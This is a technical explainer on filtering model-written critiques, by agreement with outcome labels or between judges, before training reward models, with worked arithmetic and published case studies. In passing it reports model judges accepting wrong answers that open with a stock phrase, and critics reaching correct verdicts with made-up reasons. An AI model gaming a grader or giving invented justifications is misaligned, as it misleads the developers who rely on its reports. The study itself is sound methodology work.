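# Filtering model-written critiques by outcome agreement and consensus before training reward models

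## What is filtered, and why

A reward model scores the output of another model. It is mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models in two stages. First, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask people to mark the better answer in each pair, and train the reward model to predict those marks. Then a language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model is used because people could not read every answer, and its mistakes directly affect the language model's training.

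The classic reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, training minimises −log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's.

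A score alone comes with no reasons, so many developers now have a language model first write a critique, which assesses one or more answers and ends in a verdict. The verdict is the part a program can check. It can be a choice of the better answer, a judgment of whether an answer is right, or the location of the first wrong step in a solution. Model-written critiques are easy to produce, but many are wrong, so developers usually discard those whose verdict disagrees with some reference before training on the rest.

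### Two ways into the reward model

A reward model can take a critique as extra input and still output a number. Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, prompted a language model to write a short critique of each answer, appended it to the answer, and trained the reward model on the combined text. The loss is unchanged except that r now takes both the answer and its critique as input. The same language model must then be available to write critiques whenever the reward model is used.

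The other way is to use a generative reward model, which outputs a written critique. A program then extracts the score or choice from the text. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), Liu, Wang and colleagues describe a version built at DeepSeek whose critique gives each answer a whole-number score from 1 to 10. Other versions pick answer A or answer B. One advantage, according to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, is that the critique can explain the score and suggest improvements.

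Both designs have versions that judge individual steps. A process reward model scores every step of a solution, while an outcome reward model judges only the final answer. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) separates discriminative process reward models, which map each step directly to a number, from generative ones, which write out a check of each step before judging it. The output formats in *ScalePRM* (2025) build on one another. Its outcome model prints only "Yes" or "No", its process model prints "correct" or "incorrect" for each step and then a final verdict, and a third model adds a written rationale before each step's mark. A critique from the third model contains many verdicts, so a filter has more to check.

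A bad critique used as input gives the scoring layer misleading information about one answer, and the layer may learn to give such critiques little weight. But if a generative reward model is trained to produce that critique, it learns to write similar ones.

### Whether poor critiques do harm

Filtering critiques is useful only if their quality affects the reward model. The older evidence that it does comes from Ye and colleagues, who trained reward models on 5,000 human preference pairs, with critiques from one of six language models or with none. They measured accuracy as the share of test pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. On the smallest starting model, LLaMA2-7B, critiques from GPT-4 Turbo raised accuracy on reasoning questions from 0.55 to 0.75, while critiques from the much weaker LLaMA2-7B-Chat lowered it to 0.43. The weaker model's critiques also lowered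 accuracy on safety prompts from 0.60 to 0.39 and on a set of trick questions from 0.64 to 0.49. However, they raised accuracy on open-ended chat from 0.20 to 0.57 and on PandaLM, a separate test set labelled by three human annotators, from 0.25 to 0.40. The chat gain is hard to interpret because the baseline is far below chance.

The harm varied by model. On a 35-billion-parameter base model, the same weak critiques barely changed the scores for reasoning, safety, trick questions and chat, and they raised the PandaLM score from 0.37 to 0.44. On Command R, which had already gone through preference training, critiques from all six sources, including GPT-4 Turbo, lowered accuracy on chat, safety and reasoning. The experiment also changes the critique writer, so the critiques differ in style and length as well as correctness. It therefore shows that the source of a critique matters a great deal,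 but it provides weaker evidence about the effect of incorrect critiques specifically.

*MM-RLHF* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of the critique. Its reward model, built on a 7-billion-parameter model that reads text, images and video, writes a critique and then uses it to score the answer. Without any critique training, the model picked the preferred answer in 75% of 170 test pairs. After training on human critiques that GPT-4o had expanded, it reached 85% when scoring with its own critiques. Replacing those with human critiques at scoring time, with nothing else changed, raised accuracy to 93%. That gain is only about 14 pairs, and a human critique written to justify a ranking partly reveals the ranking, so 93% is better treated as an upper limit than as a target. A smaller result also suggests that critique quality matters. Averaging scores over several sampled critiques made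 the model worse, which the paper attributes to occasional inaccurate critiques.

Liu and colleagues tried something close to a filter. They had GPT-4o write principles (criteria for judging a particular set of answers) and kept those that led to scores in line with the known labels. Gemma-2-27B scored 64.0 on a set of hard chat comparisons with principles it wrote itself and 68.0 with the filtered ones. GPT-4o scored 75.9 and 77.8, respectively. The selection seems to have used the test items' own labels, so some of the gain may be leakage.

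One remedy is to have people write the critiques. Ye and colleagues trained on a small number of human critiques and found slightly higher accuracy than with GPT-4 Turbo's. But *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes human critiques as difficult and resource-intensive to collect, and in *EnGRICH* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues have them for only 12,000 of the 60,000 preference pairs in their training mixture. For the rest, developers depend on model-written critiques and some way of sorting them.

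### One critique, followed through

Take an invented case. The question is how long a train journey lasts if the train leaves at 14:50 and arrives at 16:35. Answer A says 1 hour 45 minutes. Answer B shows its working: 16 minus 14 is 2 hours, 50 minus 35 is 15 minutes, so the journey lasts 2 hours 15 minutes. A language model, asked to compare them, writes:

> Answer A correctly counts ten minutes to 15:00, then 1 hour 35 minutes. Answer B adds 15 minutes to the 2 hours when it should subtract them. Verdict: A.

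The outcome label, the reference for this pair, is also A.

1. **Sample.** The developer draws several critiques of the same pair from the model, say eight, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. **Parse.** A script looks for the verdict at the end of each. A critique with no readable verdict drops out here.
3. **Compare.** The script sets each verdict beside the outcome label.
4. **Keep or drop.** The critique above says A, the label says A, and it stays. A critique that ended in B would go.
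5. **Train.** The survivors become training text. A generative reward model learns to reproduce them word by word, given the question and the two answers.

This is rejection sampling, which means drawing many samples from a model and keeping only those that pass a test. The share kept is the retention rate. In practice, pipelines add further rules. For example, Liu and colleagues keep a critique only if the answer with the best label gets a strictly higher score than every other answer, so a tie counts as a failure. They also discard any item on which all the sampled critiques were correct, because they consider it too easy to teach the model anything. They then move to reinforcement learning, where the same comparison sets the reward (1 for a match and −1 for a miss) instead of serving as a separate filter.

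### What a verdict can be checked against

In the example, the outcome label was given. In mathematics and other fields with a known final answer, producing this label takes almost no effort because it only requires comparing strings. Where no such answer exists, as with a poem or a piece of advice, the label is a human preference, which takes far more work to collect. The annotation for *MM-RLHF* took more than 50 annotators two months, and a single question in one of its harder categories took over eight minutes on average. Human preferences can also be uncertain. In the training data that Ye and colleagues used, one annotator judged each pair, and 86.6% of the preferences were only "slightly better". Labeling individual steps takes even more work. Zheng and colleagues describe human checking of each step as high in fidelity but resource-intensive and limited in scale.

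People without labels can compare a critique's verdict with that of a second judge, meaning any language model prompted or trained to give verdicts. A consensus filter keeps an item when two or more judges agree. This requires one more model run per critique and works on any task, including writing a poem. But judges can agree and still be wrong, since two with similar training can make the same mistake.

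The Monte Carlo estimate scores each step, without human labour, by the share of continuations sampled from that step that reach the correct final answer. It requires many generations per step and works only where a program can check the final answer.

None of these is the best reference everywhere. *CriticSearch* (2025) compared several with human annotations of which turns were useful in runs by search agents, models that answer a question through a series of web or database searches. A 30-billion-parameter judge agreed with the annotators more closely than Monte Carlo estimates did, and copying the final outcome onto every turn agreed least. A run that ends in the right answer can easily contain a useless search. The comparison is small, and in the method's standard set-up the judge is also given the correct answer, which a judge without labels would not have.

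### Where the practice comes from

The rule of keeping only text that leads to the correct outcome was applied to rationales before it was applied to critiques. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) tried to improve a language model's reasoning without human-written solutions. They prompted the model to produce a rationale and an answer for each question, kept the rationales that ended in the correct answer, fine-tuned the original model on those, and repeated the process with the improved model. On CommonsenseQA, a five-way multiple-choice test, the basic loop reached 68.8%, against 60.0% for the same model trained to give answers directly, while using only 69.7% of the training questions. On a set of school mathematics problems, only 25.0% of the questions yielded a rationale that passed the filter. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) describes the same rule as background for training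 judges, where the rationale supports a preference instead of an answer.

Two other current practices also appear in that paper. For questions the model got wrong, Zelikman and colleagues put the correct answer in the prompt, asked for a rationale leading to it, and trained on the result as though there had been no hint. This raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA to 72.5%. Liu and colleagues do the same with critiques when the model almost never reaches the right verdict unaided, and they noticed that hinted critiques sometimes take shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks. Removing the hinted critiques from their fine-tuning data lowered scores across benchmarks by 0.8 points, compared with 1.4 points for removing the unhinted ones. Zelikman and colleagues also suggested that, for questions without known answers, the majority vote of many sampled solutions could serve as the reference, which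 is the basic idea of a consensus filter.

Filtering by outcome assumes that rationales leading to correct answers are better than those leading to wrong ones, as STaR openly states. But guessing on a five-way question is right about 20% of the time, whatever the reasoning. When STaR sampled with more randomness to get more rationales through the filter, it got more correct answers with incorrect reasoning, and in arithmetic the written working became nonsense. STaR warns that binary decisions "yield many poor rationales" and leaves the filtering of bad reasoning in such settings as an open problem. That warning applies to critiques that pick between two answers, since each is a binary decision.

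### A wrong verdict and a wrong reason

Go back to the train. Another of the eight sampled critiques might run:

> Answer A is set out more neatly. Answer B misreads the departure time as 14:20. Verdict: A.

The filter keeps this critique, as it kept the good one, because the verdict is correct. But the first reason is irrelevant and the second is false, since answer B's working uses 14:50. The second reason looks plausible because a departure at 14:20 would give 2 hours 15 minutes. The filter also drops critiques that contain correct working but end with "Verdict: B" by mistake.

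A filter's output needs two measurements. Label precision is the share of kept items whose verdict is correct. The soundness rate is the share of critiques whose stated reasons support a correct verdict. A correct verdict that rests on false, trivial or irrelevant reasons is a case of spurious correctness, and comparing verdicts will not remove it.

Outcome filtering was invented for solutions and is less reliable for critiques. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) notes that a model seldom makes an error partway through a solution and still reaches the correct final answer, whereas critiques with faulty steps and a correct final judgement are a real source of noise in the reward. Li and colleagues explain that with only two possible outcomes, an unreliable critique can easily reach the right one, and training then reinforces it. A judge that guessed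 at random would get about four of its eight critiques through the filter. Trained judges do much better than that, but in *Critique to Verify* (2025), people who read small samples of critiques whose verdicts had all passed rejection sampling found the content accurate in only 77% to 80%.

Filtering critiques by their verdict on every step, rather than only their final verdict, can give better training data. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) filtered model-written checks of step-by-step solutions both ways. Requiring only the final verdict to match left 128,000 checks, while requiring the mark on every step to match step labels left 65,000. A small model trained on the 128,000 was a substantially worse verifier than one trained on the 65,000. But the stricter filter still doesn't check the reasons behind the marks, so a critique can pass with a bad reason for every step.

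## How much precision a filter can add: the arithmetic

Three numbers determine how many critiques with bad reasons pass an outcome filter, so a developer can estimate the filter's effect before running it.

Let s be the share of critiques with sound reasons before filtering. A critique counts as sound here if its reasons support the correct verdict, even if the model then slips and writes the wrong letter at the end. Let a be the chance that a sound critique gives the correct verdict, and b the chance that an unsound one does. With perfect labels, the filter keeps a share sa + (1 − s)b of all critiques. The sound ones make up sa of that, so the soundness rate after filtering is

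sa / (sa + (1 − s)b)

Suppose 1,000 critiques each choose between two answers, with s = 0.6, a = 0.95 and b = 0.5. Of the 600 sound critiques, 570 give the correct verdict, and 200 of the 400 unsound ones do so by chance. The filter keeps these 770 critiques. This raises label precision from 77% to 100%, but soundness only from 60% to 74%, because the other 26% of the kept critiques are spuriously correct.

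The formula is easier to use with odds. Filtering multiplies the odds that a critique is sound by a/b, which is 1.9 in the example. If unsound critiques choose between two answers at random, a/b can't exceed 2, so the filter can at most double the odds. Sampling more critiques increases the number that pass the filter but doesn't change a/b. To end with 90% sound critiques in the example, the developer would have to start with about 83%.

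Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) use the same formula, with a = 1, for solutions to mathematics problems in *Mining or Synthesis?*. They write the flawed share of passing solutions as (1 − α)ε/ρ, where α is the share of all solutions that are truly correct, ε is the chance that a flawed solution passes, and ρ is the share of all solutions that pass. If ε stays fixed, the flawed share grows as α falls. To check this, they grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed to produce a passing solution, and human experts re-examined a random sample of the passing solutions. The experts rejected 28% where the model needed two attempts, 35% where it needed three or four, and 49% where it needed five to eight. These groups leave out problems that the model solved at the first attempt, so the rate over all problems should be lower. Two language models did the same check and found far fewer flaws,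 24.4% and 12.6% in the last group. A developer who uses only a model to estimate spurious correctness may therefore underestimate it.

For two-way verdicts, if a is 1 and b is one half, the soundness rate depends only on the judge's accuracy, A. It is 2A − 1 before filtering and 2 − 1/A after it. After filtering, 75% of critiques would be sound for a judge that is right 80% of the time, and 33% for one that is right 60% of the time. Setting a near 1 seems safe, since *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found that wrong verdicts almost always come with flawed critiques, but the value of b is much less certain.

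### The number of possible verdicts

Now suppose each critique assesses an eight-step solution, and its verdict is either the number of the first wrong step or "no error". There are nine possible verdicts, so a blind guess passes one time in nine. The 570 sound critiques pass as before, but only about 44 of the 400 unsound ones do. The filter keeps about 614 critiques, and 93% of them are sound.

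The whole difference comes from the check being harder to pass by luck, since the critiques were no better to begin with. The table shows how other starting soundness rates change after filtering, with a = 0.95 and evenly spread guesses.

| Sound before filtering | 2 possible verdicts | 4 possible verdicts | 9 possible verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45% | 62% | 79% |
| 60% | 74% | 85% | 93% |
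| 90% | 94% | 97% | 99% |

The number of possible verdicts largely determines how much a correct verdict reveals about the reasons behind it. For this reason, developers of mathematics models often drop multiple-choice questions or rewrite them as fill-in-the-blank questions, but *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* says that a pairwise comparison can't be restructured this way. That is true if a developer has only labelled pairs, but a developer with labelled rankings of four answers can ask for the best of the four, which lowers b to 1/4. Asking for scores from 1 to 10 doesn't help by itself, because the verdict is still two-way if the script only checks which of two answers scored higher.

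Setting b to one over the number of verdicts assumes that unsound critiques spread their verdicts evenly and contain no information about the correct one. Either assumption may be wrong. If 40% of the solutions in the nine-verdict case contain no error, unsound critiques that always report "no error" pass 40% of the time. Raising b to 0.4 lowers the share of sound critiques after filtering from 93% to 78%. The developer can limit this effect by balancing the data so that no single verdict is very common.

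A model can also reach the right verdict without being able to justify it. Suppose that the unsound critiques in the two-answer example are right 70% of the time, because the model can identify the better answer but makes up its reasons. The judge's accuracy rises from 77% to 85%, but the share of sound critiques among those that pass the filter falls from 74% to 67%, so a more accurate judge can leave the developer with worse critiques.

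Mathematics with open-ended answers should be close to the ideal case, since a blind guess almost never matches, but b isn't zero even there. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) estimated from manual inspection that about 8% of a model's correct answers on a set of competition problems had incomplete or incorrect reasoning, and 30% at the hardest level. If half of all the solutions had been sound, 8% would put b at about 0.09, the same as guessing at random among eleven or twelve answers.

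*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes how such cases arise. In one, a small model found x = −5 where the correct value was 5, but the question asked for |x|, so the mistake didn't matter. In another, it wrote the correct x = 1003 without justification after some confused steps. The paper considers memorised answers, easy problems and guessable answers as possible causes of such unjustified jumps. A critic that has seen a problem before could likewise give the right verdict from memory, however many verdicts were possible.

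### Wrong labels

Now suppose that 10% of the outcome labels in the two-answer example are wrong, and that label errors are independent of critique errors. Of the 770 critiques with correct verdicts, the filter keeps the 693 that match their label and drops the 77 whose label is wrong. Of the 230 with wrong verdicts, it keeps the 23 that match a wrong label. Among the 716 critiques it keeps, label precision is about 97% and soundness is 72%, compared with 100% and 74% when all the labels are correct.

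That is a small loss of precision for such noisy labels. The more serious loss is that the filter now discards 57 critiques with sound reasons and correct verdicts. Of all the critiques it discards, 27% have correct verdicts. The share can be higher in practice. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of mathematics data in which over 38% of the responses that a rule-based checker marked wrong were correct. Such checkers can reject a valid answer because of its format or because it uses an equivalent algebraic form.

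More possible verdicts help here too, because with nine verdicts a wrong critique and a wrong label seldom match on the same wrong step. If the errors are spread evenly, label precision is about 99% with the same 10% of labels wrong.

Cai and colleagues offer an alternative to discarding in reinforcement learning. They describe a checker by two fixed rates, ρ₀ for accepting wrong responses and ρ₁ for rejecting correct ones, and replace the observed reward R (1 or 0) with (R − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁). If both rates are 10%, a match earns 1.125 and a mismatch −0.125. If the developer knows both rates, the corrected reward equals, on average, the reward a perfect checker would give. In their experiments on mathematics, the correction improved training under both artificial and real checker errors. For critiques, however, it would only repair the effect of wrong labels, so a critique that guessed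 the right answer but gave nonsensical reasons would still earn the full reward.

Their correction and the calculation of 97% above both assume that error rates are the same for every item and unrelated to what the model writes. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real checkers break this assumption. They cite model judges that accepted 35% to 66.8% of wrong answers that opened with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step. Human labels could go wrong in a similar way. If annotators and the critic both favour longer answers, they will tend to make errors on the same items, and label precision will be below 97%.

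### Two fallible sources

The calculation for a noisy label works just as well for a second judge. Let two sources give two-way verdicts with accuracies p and q, and let their errors be independent, so that knowing one source is wrong about an item says nothing about the other. Both are right with probability pq and both are wrong with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). With only two verdicts available, two wrong sources always agree. The label precision of a consensus filter is therefore

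pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

Two judges with accuracies of 0.80 and 0.85 are both right on 68% of items and both wrong on 3%. They agree on 71%, and they are right on 96% of those. The better judge alone would be right on 85% of all items. A developer who keeps only the items the judges agree on gives up 29% of the data and removes most of the errors.

The formula is again simpler in odds, because the two judges' odds of being right multiply when they agree. The odds are 4 to 1 for the weaker judge and about 5.7 to 1 for the stronger, which gives about 23 to 1 when they agree. Requiring agreement from a third independent judge with accuracy 0.80 would raise label precision to 99%, but the filter would then keep only 55% of the items. A judge that guesses at random has odds of 1 to 1, so requiring its agreement adds no precision and discards half the data.

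Agreement improves reasons even less than it improves verdicts. If the second judge sees only the answers and not the critique, its verdict is evidence about the critique's reasons only to the extent that it indicates whether the critique's verdict is right. In the two-answer example, 71% of the critiques that survive filtering by a second judge with accuracy 0.85 would be sound. No such judge can raise that share above 74%, because even a perfect one would keep the same critiques as a perfect outcome label.

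The independence assumption is the weak point, because errors that the judges share raise the agreement rate and lower label precision. If the assumption holds, a developer can estimate the judges' accuracy from agreement rates instead of labels. Wu, Lawhern and colleagues (2018), in *Agreement Rate Initialized Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Ensemble Classifier Aggregation*, did this with classifiers of brain signals. They write the agreement rate of two classifiers as 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are the error rates, which gives the same 71% for the two judges above. Two judges give only one equation for two unknown error rates, so the method needs a third judge, which brings the total to three equations and three unknowns. For example, agreement rates of 71%, 65% and 67.5% among three better-than-chance judges imply accuracies of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.75. Platanios, Poon and colleagues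 (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, started from the same intuition that classifiers which agree are more likely to be right. They added logical constraints between classes and got within a few percentage points of the true accuracies on four data sets.

*Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (Brodley and Friedl, 2011) uses "consensus filter" for nearly the opposite rule, which discards an item only if every classifier contradicts its existing label. Suppose three independent classifiers each wrongly reject 10% of good labels and wrongly accept 10% of bad ones. This rule would discard only 0.1% of the good labels but keep 27% of the bad ones. Keeping an item only if all three classifiers accept its label would discard 27% of the good labels and keep 0.1% of the bad ones. With majority voting, both error rates would be 2.8%. Brodley and Friedl recommend their more lenient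 rule when data are scarce and majority voting when data are plentiful.

### Whether cleaner labels make a better model

Higher label precision is useful only if it improves the model trained on the kept data, and theoretical results on whether it does are mixed. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) studies a simple classifier trained on binary labels that another model produced. A checker keeps each correct label with probability φ and each wrong one with probability ψ. With unlimited data, the classifier becomes perfect as long as the share of wrong labels before filtering is below 1/(1 + ψ/φ). Above that threshold, wrong labels outnumber correct ones among the kept items, and the classifier learns the exact opposite of the truth.

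In the example with 10% label noise, φ is 0.9 and ψ is 0.1, so the classifier would tolerate 90% wrong verdicts before filtering. Without any filter it would tolerate just under 50%, so the 23% in the example would do no harm. These limits are far too optimistic for critiques, because the result relies on unlimited data to average out the errors, which a developer with a few thousand critiques doesn't have. The result also covers only labels, while a generative reward model learns to write the reasons too.

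The ratio ψ/φ is still useful to measure when choosing a checker. In their news summarisation experiment, Feng and colleagues got worse results when Llama-3 selected summaries written by Llama-2 than when Llama-2 selected its own, although Llama-3 is the stronger model. A developer should therefore measure how often a candidate checker keeps right and wrong verdicts on the critiques in question, rather than rely on its general ability.

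In *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) extend the theory to limited data. They derive the exact test error of a linear classifier when a fallible checker keeps only the labels that match its own. The error depends on the amount of data, the accuracy of the label source and the checker, and how similar those two are. Filtering does not always help. In simulations that compared keeping hard examples with keeping random ones, using all the data gave the lowest error in three of four settings. Discarding data helped only when data was plentiful and the label source was accurate. These simulations selected examples by difficulty rather than correctness, so they are better evidence of the harm from losing data than of the benefit from removing errors.

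Brodley and Friedl directly measured the effect of removing errors. On satellite data for classifying land cover, they swapped labels between easily confused classes until 14.2% were wrong. A nearest-neighbour classifier trained on all of the data reached 76.5% accuracy. Their lenient filter raised this to 82.8%, and majority voting to 85.0%. When they added no wrong labels, majority voting made almost no difference, with 87.2% accuracy against 87.3% for the unfiltered data.

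## Filtering against known outcomes

When a developer already has labels, an outcome filter only has to compare each critique's verdict with the label. It is harder to decide details such as how many critiques to sample and how many of those that pass to keep. There is little published guidance on these decisions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook that covers the same procedure for ordinary answers, notes that the literature documents such details poorly and that many of these choices have to be made by experiment.

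### Running the filter

*Process Reward Models That Think* gives a fairly complete recipe for ThinkPRM, its generative process reward model. The critiques mark each step of a mathematics solution correct or incorrect. The solutions come from PRM800K, a data set of model-written solutions whose steps people had already marked. The researchers had QwQ-32B-Preview, an openly available reasoning model, write four critiques of each solution and continued until 1,000 critiques had passed the filter.

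They sampled at a temperature of 0.1. Temperature sets how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, and at 0.1 the four critiques will usually be very similar, so if the first fails, the other three probably will too. In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) drew ten critiques of each answer at a temperature of 0.9. This gives a hard item more chances to pass, but it also makes it more likely that a bad critique will pass by luck.

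QwQ had to put "correct" or "incorrect" in a box after every step, and a script then dropped any critique with a missing or malformed verdict. Untrained judges often fail this way. Some solve the problem from scratch instead of checking the solution, and others repeat themselves until they reach the length limit.

The researchers also dropped critiques longer than 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words). In tests of an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge, accurate critiques were typically under 3,000 tokens, while inaccurate ones varied more in length, with a spike at 7,000 to 8,000. A length limit can therefore remove many inaccurate critiques without using any labels. It probably removed few accurate ones here, since the longest critique in the final set had 3,669 tokens.

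The researchers then compared each critique's verdicts with the human marks and dropped the whole critique if any verdict didn't match. They cleaned up the remaining critiques, which included deleting any text after the last verdict. This prevents the model from learning to give a verdict and then contradict it.

They also kept the set roughly balanced, with 486 correct solutions and 514 incorrect ones. Balance matters because 92.3% of the step marks in the set are "correct". A critic that approved every step would fail on every solution that contains an error but pass on all the others. In one training example, the critique of a seven-step calculation of a square's area mostly restates each step and approves it. Its reasons are true, but a critic that approved everything could write nearly the same text. Balancing the set limits such critiques to about half of the data.

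### How many survivors to keep

Several critiques of the same item often pass the filter. Keeping all of them favours easy items, because an item the judge gets right seven times out of eight contributes seven critiques, while an item it gets right once contributes one. Keeping one critique per item removes this imbalance. The textbook mentions this option for ordinary answers, and Yu and colleagues keep two critiques per answer.

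However, such a cap can cancel the filter's benefit. Suppose a developer samples eight critiques for each of 1,000 pairs of answers. On 600 pairs, all the critiques are sound and 95% of them give the correct verdict. On the other 400, the reasoning is made up and the verdict is correct half the time by chance. If the developer keeps every critique that passes, 74% will be sound, as in the earlier calculation. If the developer keeps only one passing critique per pair, 60% will be sound, the same as before filtering. This is because at least one of eight random verdicts is correct 99.6% of the time, so nearly all of the 400 pairs still contribute an unsound critique.

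One remedy is to keep critiques only from pairs where enough of the eight verdicts match the label. With a threshold of six, 99% of the understood pairs qualify but only 14% of the guessed ones do. If one critique is kept from each qualifying pair, 91% of the kept critiques are sound. The rule also removes pairs on which the model only occasionally finds the right reasons, and it may have the most to learn from those.

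Some recipes, including that of Liu and colleagues, do the reverse and discard items that the judge always gets right. *EQA-RM* (2025) describes a similar filter for a reward model that scores answers to questions about an agent's physical surroundings. An auxiliary model writes several critiques with scores, without seeing the correct answer, and the filter removes both the incorrect and the "too easy" ones. In the example above, discarding every pair with eight correct verdicts would remove 66% of the understood pairs and almost none of the guessed ones. Even if the developer kept all the remaining critiques that passed, only 46% would be sound, a lower share than with no filter. Real items don't divide so neatly into understood and guessed, but with two-way verdicts a developer should check a sample by hand before adopting such a rule.

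### Critic-RM: filtering whole preference pairs

Yu and colleagues built Critic-RM at Meta to improve a reward model without critiques from a stronger model. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct writes the critiques and then becomes the reward model. The known outcome is a preference between two answers. People supplied most of these preferences, but for mathematics the researchers generated solutions and preferred the ones that reached the correct answer.

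Each critique covers one answer and gives it a score from 1 to 10. The filter averages the ten scores for each answer and keeps the pair only if the preferred answer has the higher average. The rule therefore keeps or drops whole pairs, although Yu and colleagues introduce it as keeping the critiques whose scores agree with the human label. For example, suppose each answer has four critiques instead of ten, and the preferred answer scores 8, 8, 7 and 4 while the rejected one scores 6, 7, 5 and 6. The averages are 6.75 and 6, so the filter keeps the pair, including the critique that gave the preferred answer a 4.

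A second stage reduces the ten critiques of each answer to two. In one version, Llama reads all ten and writes summaries, which should retain the points most of them share. In the other, it rates each critique from 1 to 10 and keeps the two highest-rated. Neither version uses the human label again, so the critique that gave a 4 could still reach the training set if Llama rated it highly.

Unlike filtering single critiques, averaging rarely drops a pair because of one unlucky sample, so most of the dropped pairs should be those on which Llama consistently disagrees with the label. Either Llama or the label is wrong about these pairs, and the filter removes them without distinguishing the two cases.

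The reward model learns to write a critique and then to score the answer with that critique as extra input. Training takes two passes through the data. The first teaches only critique writing, and the second gradually shifts the emphasis to predicting preferences. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a test set of 2,985 answer pairs. All four models use the same training pairs and the same base model. CLoud, an earlier method, also trains a reward model to write critiques but has no stage for improving their quality.

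| Reward model | Chat | Hard chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no critiques | 98.3 | 74.5 | 88.0 | 83.8 | 86.4 |
| CLoud | 98.0 | 75.6 | 87.6 | 89.0 | 87.6 |
| Critic-RM, summarised | 98.0 | 77.0 | 88.9 | 94.5 | 89.6 |
| Critic-RM, ranked | 97.5 | 79.6 | 90.6 | 94.1 | 90.5 |

Yu and colleagues report a gain of 3.7% to 4.7% over the standard model. These figures are relative, and accuracy rose by 3.2 to 4.1 percentage points. Accuracy also rose on CrossEval, a test set unlike the training data, from 70.1% to 73.0% with summaries and to 74.7% with ranking.

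The Critic-RM paper attributes the method's lead over CLoud to better critiques, but the two methods also differ in their training schedule. The ablation, which removes one part of the method at a time, is more informative about the filter. Accuracy fell without the pair filter, especially on hard chat, and the second stage also helped. The paper shows both effects only in a chart, so their exact size is uncertain. However, the largest gain over the standard model was on safety, and CLoud achieved about half of that gain without any filter. The filter may therefore account for only a modest part of Critic-RM's overall improvement.

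Part of the filter's benefit may also come from cleaning the preference labels. In an earlier version of the paper, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024) mention that removing the noisy pairs also improved the standard reward model, which never sees a critique. The published version leaves this sentence out. If it's right, comparing Critic-RM with and without the filter overstates what better critiques contribute. A fairer baseline would be a standard reward model trained on the same filtered pairs.

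The earlier version also indicates how much losing data to a filter might matter. With half of the training data, Critic-RM scored 89.5 with summaries and 89.8 with ranking, only 0.1 and 0.7 points below its scores with all the data. Even with 10% of the data, it scored 87.7 and 87.5, above the standard model trained on everything. So a filter that removed half the pairs at random would lower scores very little here. A real filter doesn't choose at random and could remove most of the examples of some particular kind, but the smaller volume of data alone is a weak argument against filtering in this setting.

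Yu and colleagues also tested the critiques on CriticBench, which contains answers from 17 models to reasoning questions. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 100 that is high only when a judge catches most errors and raises few false alarms. Critic-RM with summaries scored 88.3, against 80.8 for the original Llama. When a smaller model used Critic-RM's critiques to correct the answers, it got 74.3% right, compared with 67.0% using the original Llama's.

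Commonsense questions were an exception. F1 rose from 65.5 to 75.3, but the share of correct answers after revision fell from 59.3% to 57.0%. The ranked version showed the same pattern. The drop is small, but it would be expected if training had improved the verdicts but not the reasons behind them.

### ThinkPRM: matching every step

The ThinkPRM researchers fine-tuned four reasoning models on their 1,000 critiques and tested them on the two hardest parts of ProcessBench, where a judge must find the first wrong step in a math solution. All four improved, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained more than 70 F1 points.

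That gain is weak evidence about the filter's effect. Since F1 can't exceed 100, the small model must have started below 30, while random guessing scores 39.1 on one part of the test and 32.7 on the other. A judge can score below chance if many of its critiques lack a readable verdict, and training sharply reduced these failures for three of the four models. Much of the improvement probably came from learning to finish a critique in the right format, which the model might also have learned from unfiltered critiques in that format.

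The researchers call their filter crucial, citing the comparison mentioned earlier between its 65,000 critiques and the 128,000 from an outcome filter. The outcome filter kept a critique if it marked the last step "correct" and the solution's final answer was right, or if it marked the step "incorrect" and the answer was wrong.

They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on each set and used it to guide a beam search, in which a language model writes several partial solutions at once and the reward model's scores determine which ones to continue. The test problems were competition math from MATH-500. The paper gives the scores only in a chart. More data usually helps, and in a separate experiment ThinkPRM improved when its training set grew from 1,000 critiques to 65,000. The outcome-filtered set gave worse results despite being almost twice as large, so its critiques must have been of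 considerably lower quality.

However, this comparison shows only that step labels make a better filter than final answers. It has no unfiltered control, so it doesn't show whether filtering by final answers is better than not filtering.

The two totals also give a rough estimate of how many critiques with wrong marks pass an outcome filter. If both filters ran on the same pool of critiques, which seems likely, nearly all of the 65,000 should also be among the 128,000. The other 63,000 or so, about 49% of what the outcome filter kept, would then have the right overall verdict but at least one mark that contradicts the human labels. Some of those marks could be right, since human labels contain errors too.

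The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that "spurious chains may still exist" even in the strictly filtered data, and they don't estimate how many.

### Choosing between outcome labels and step labels

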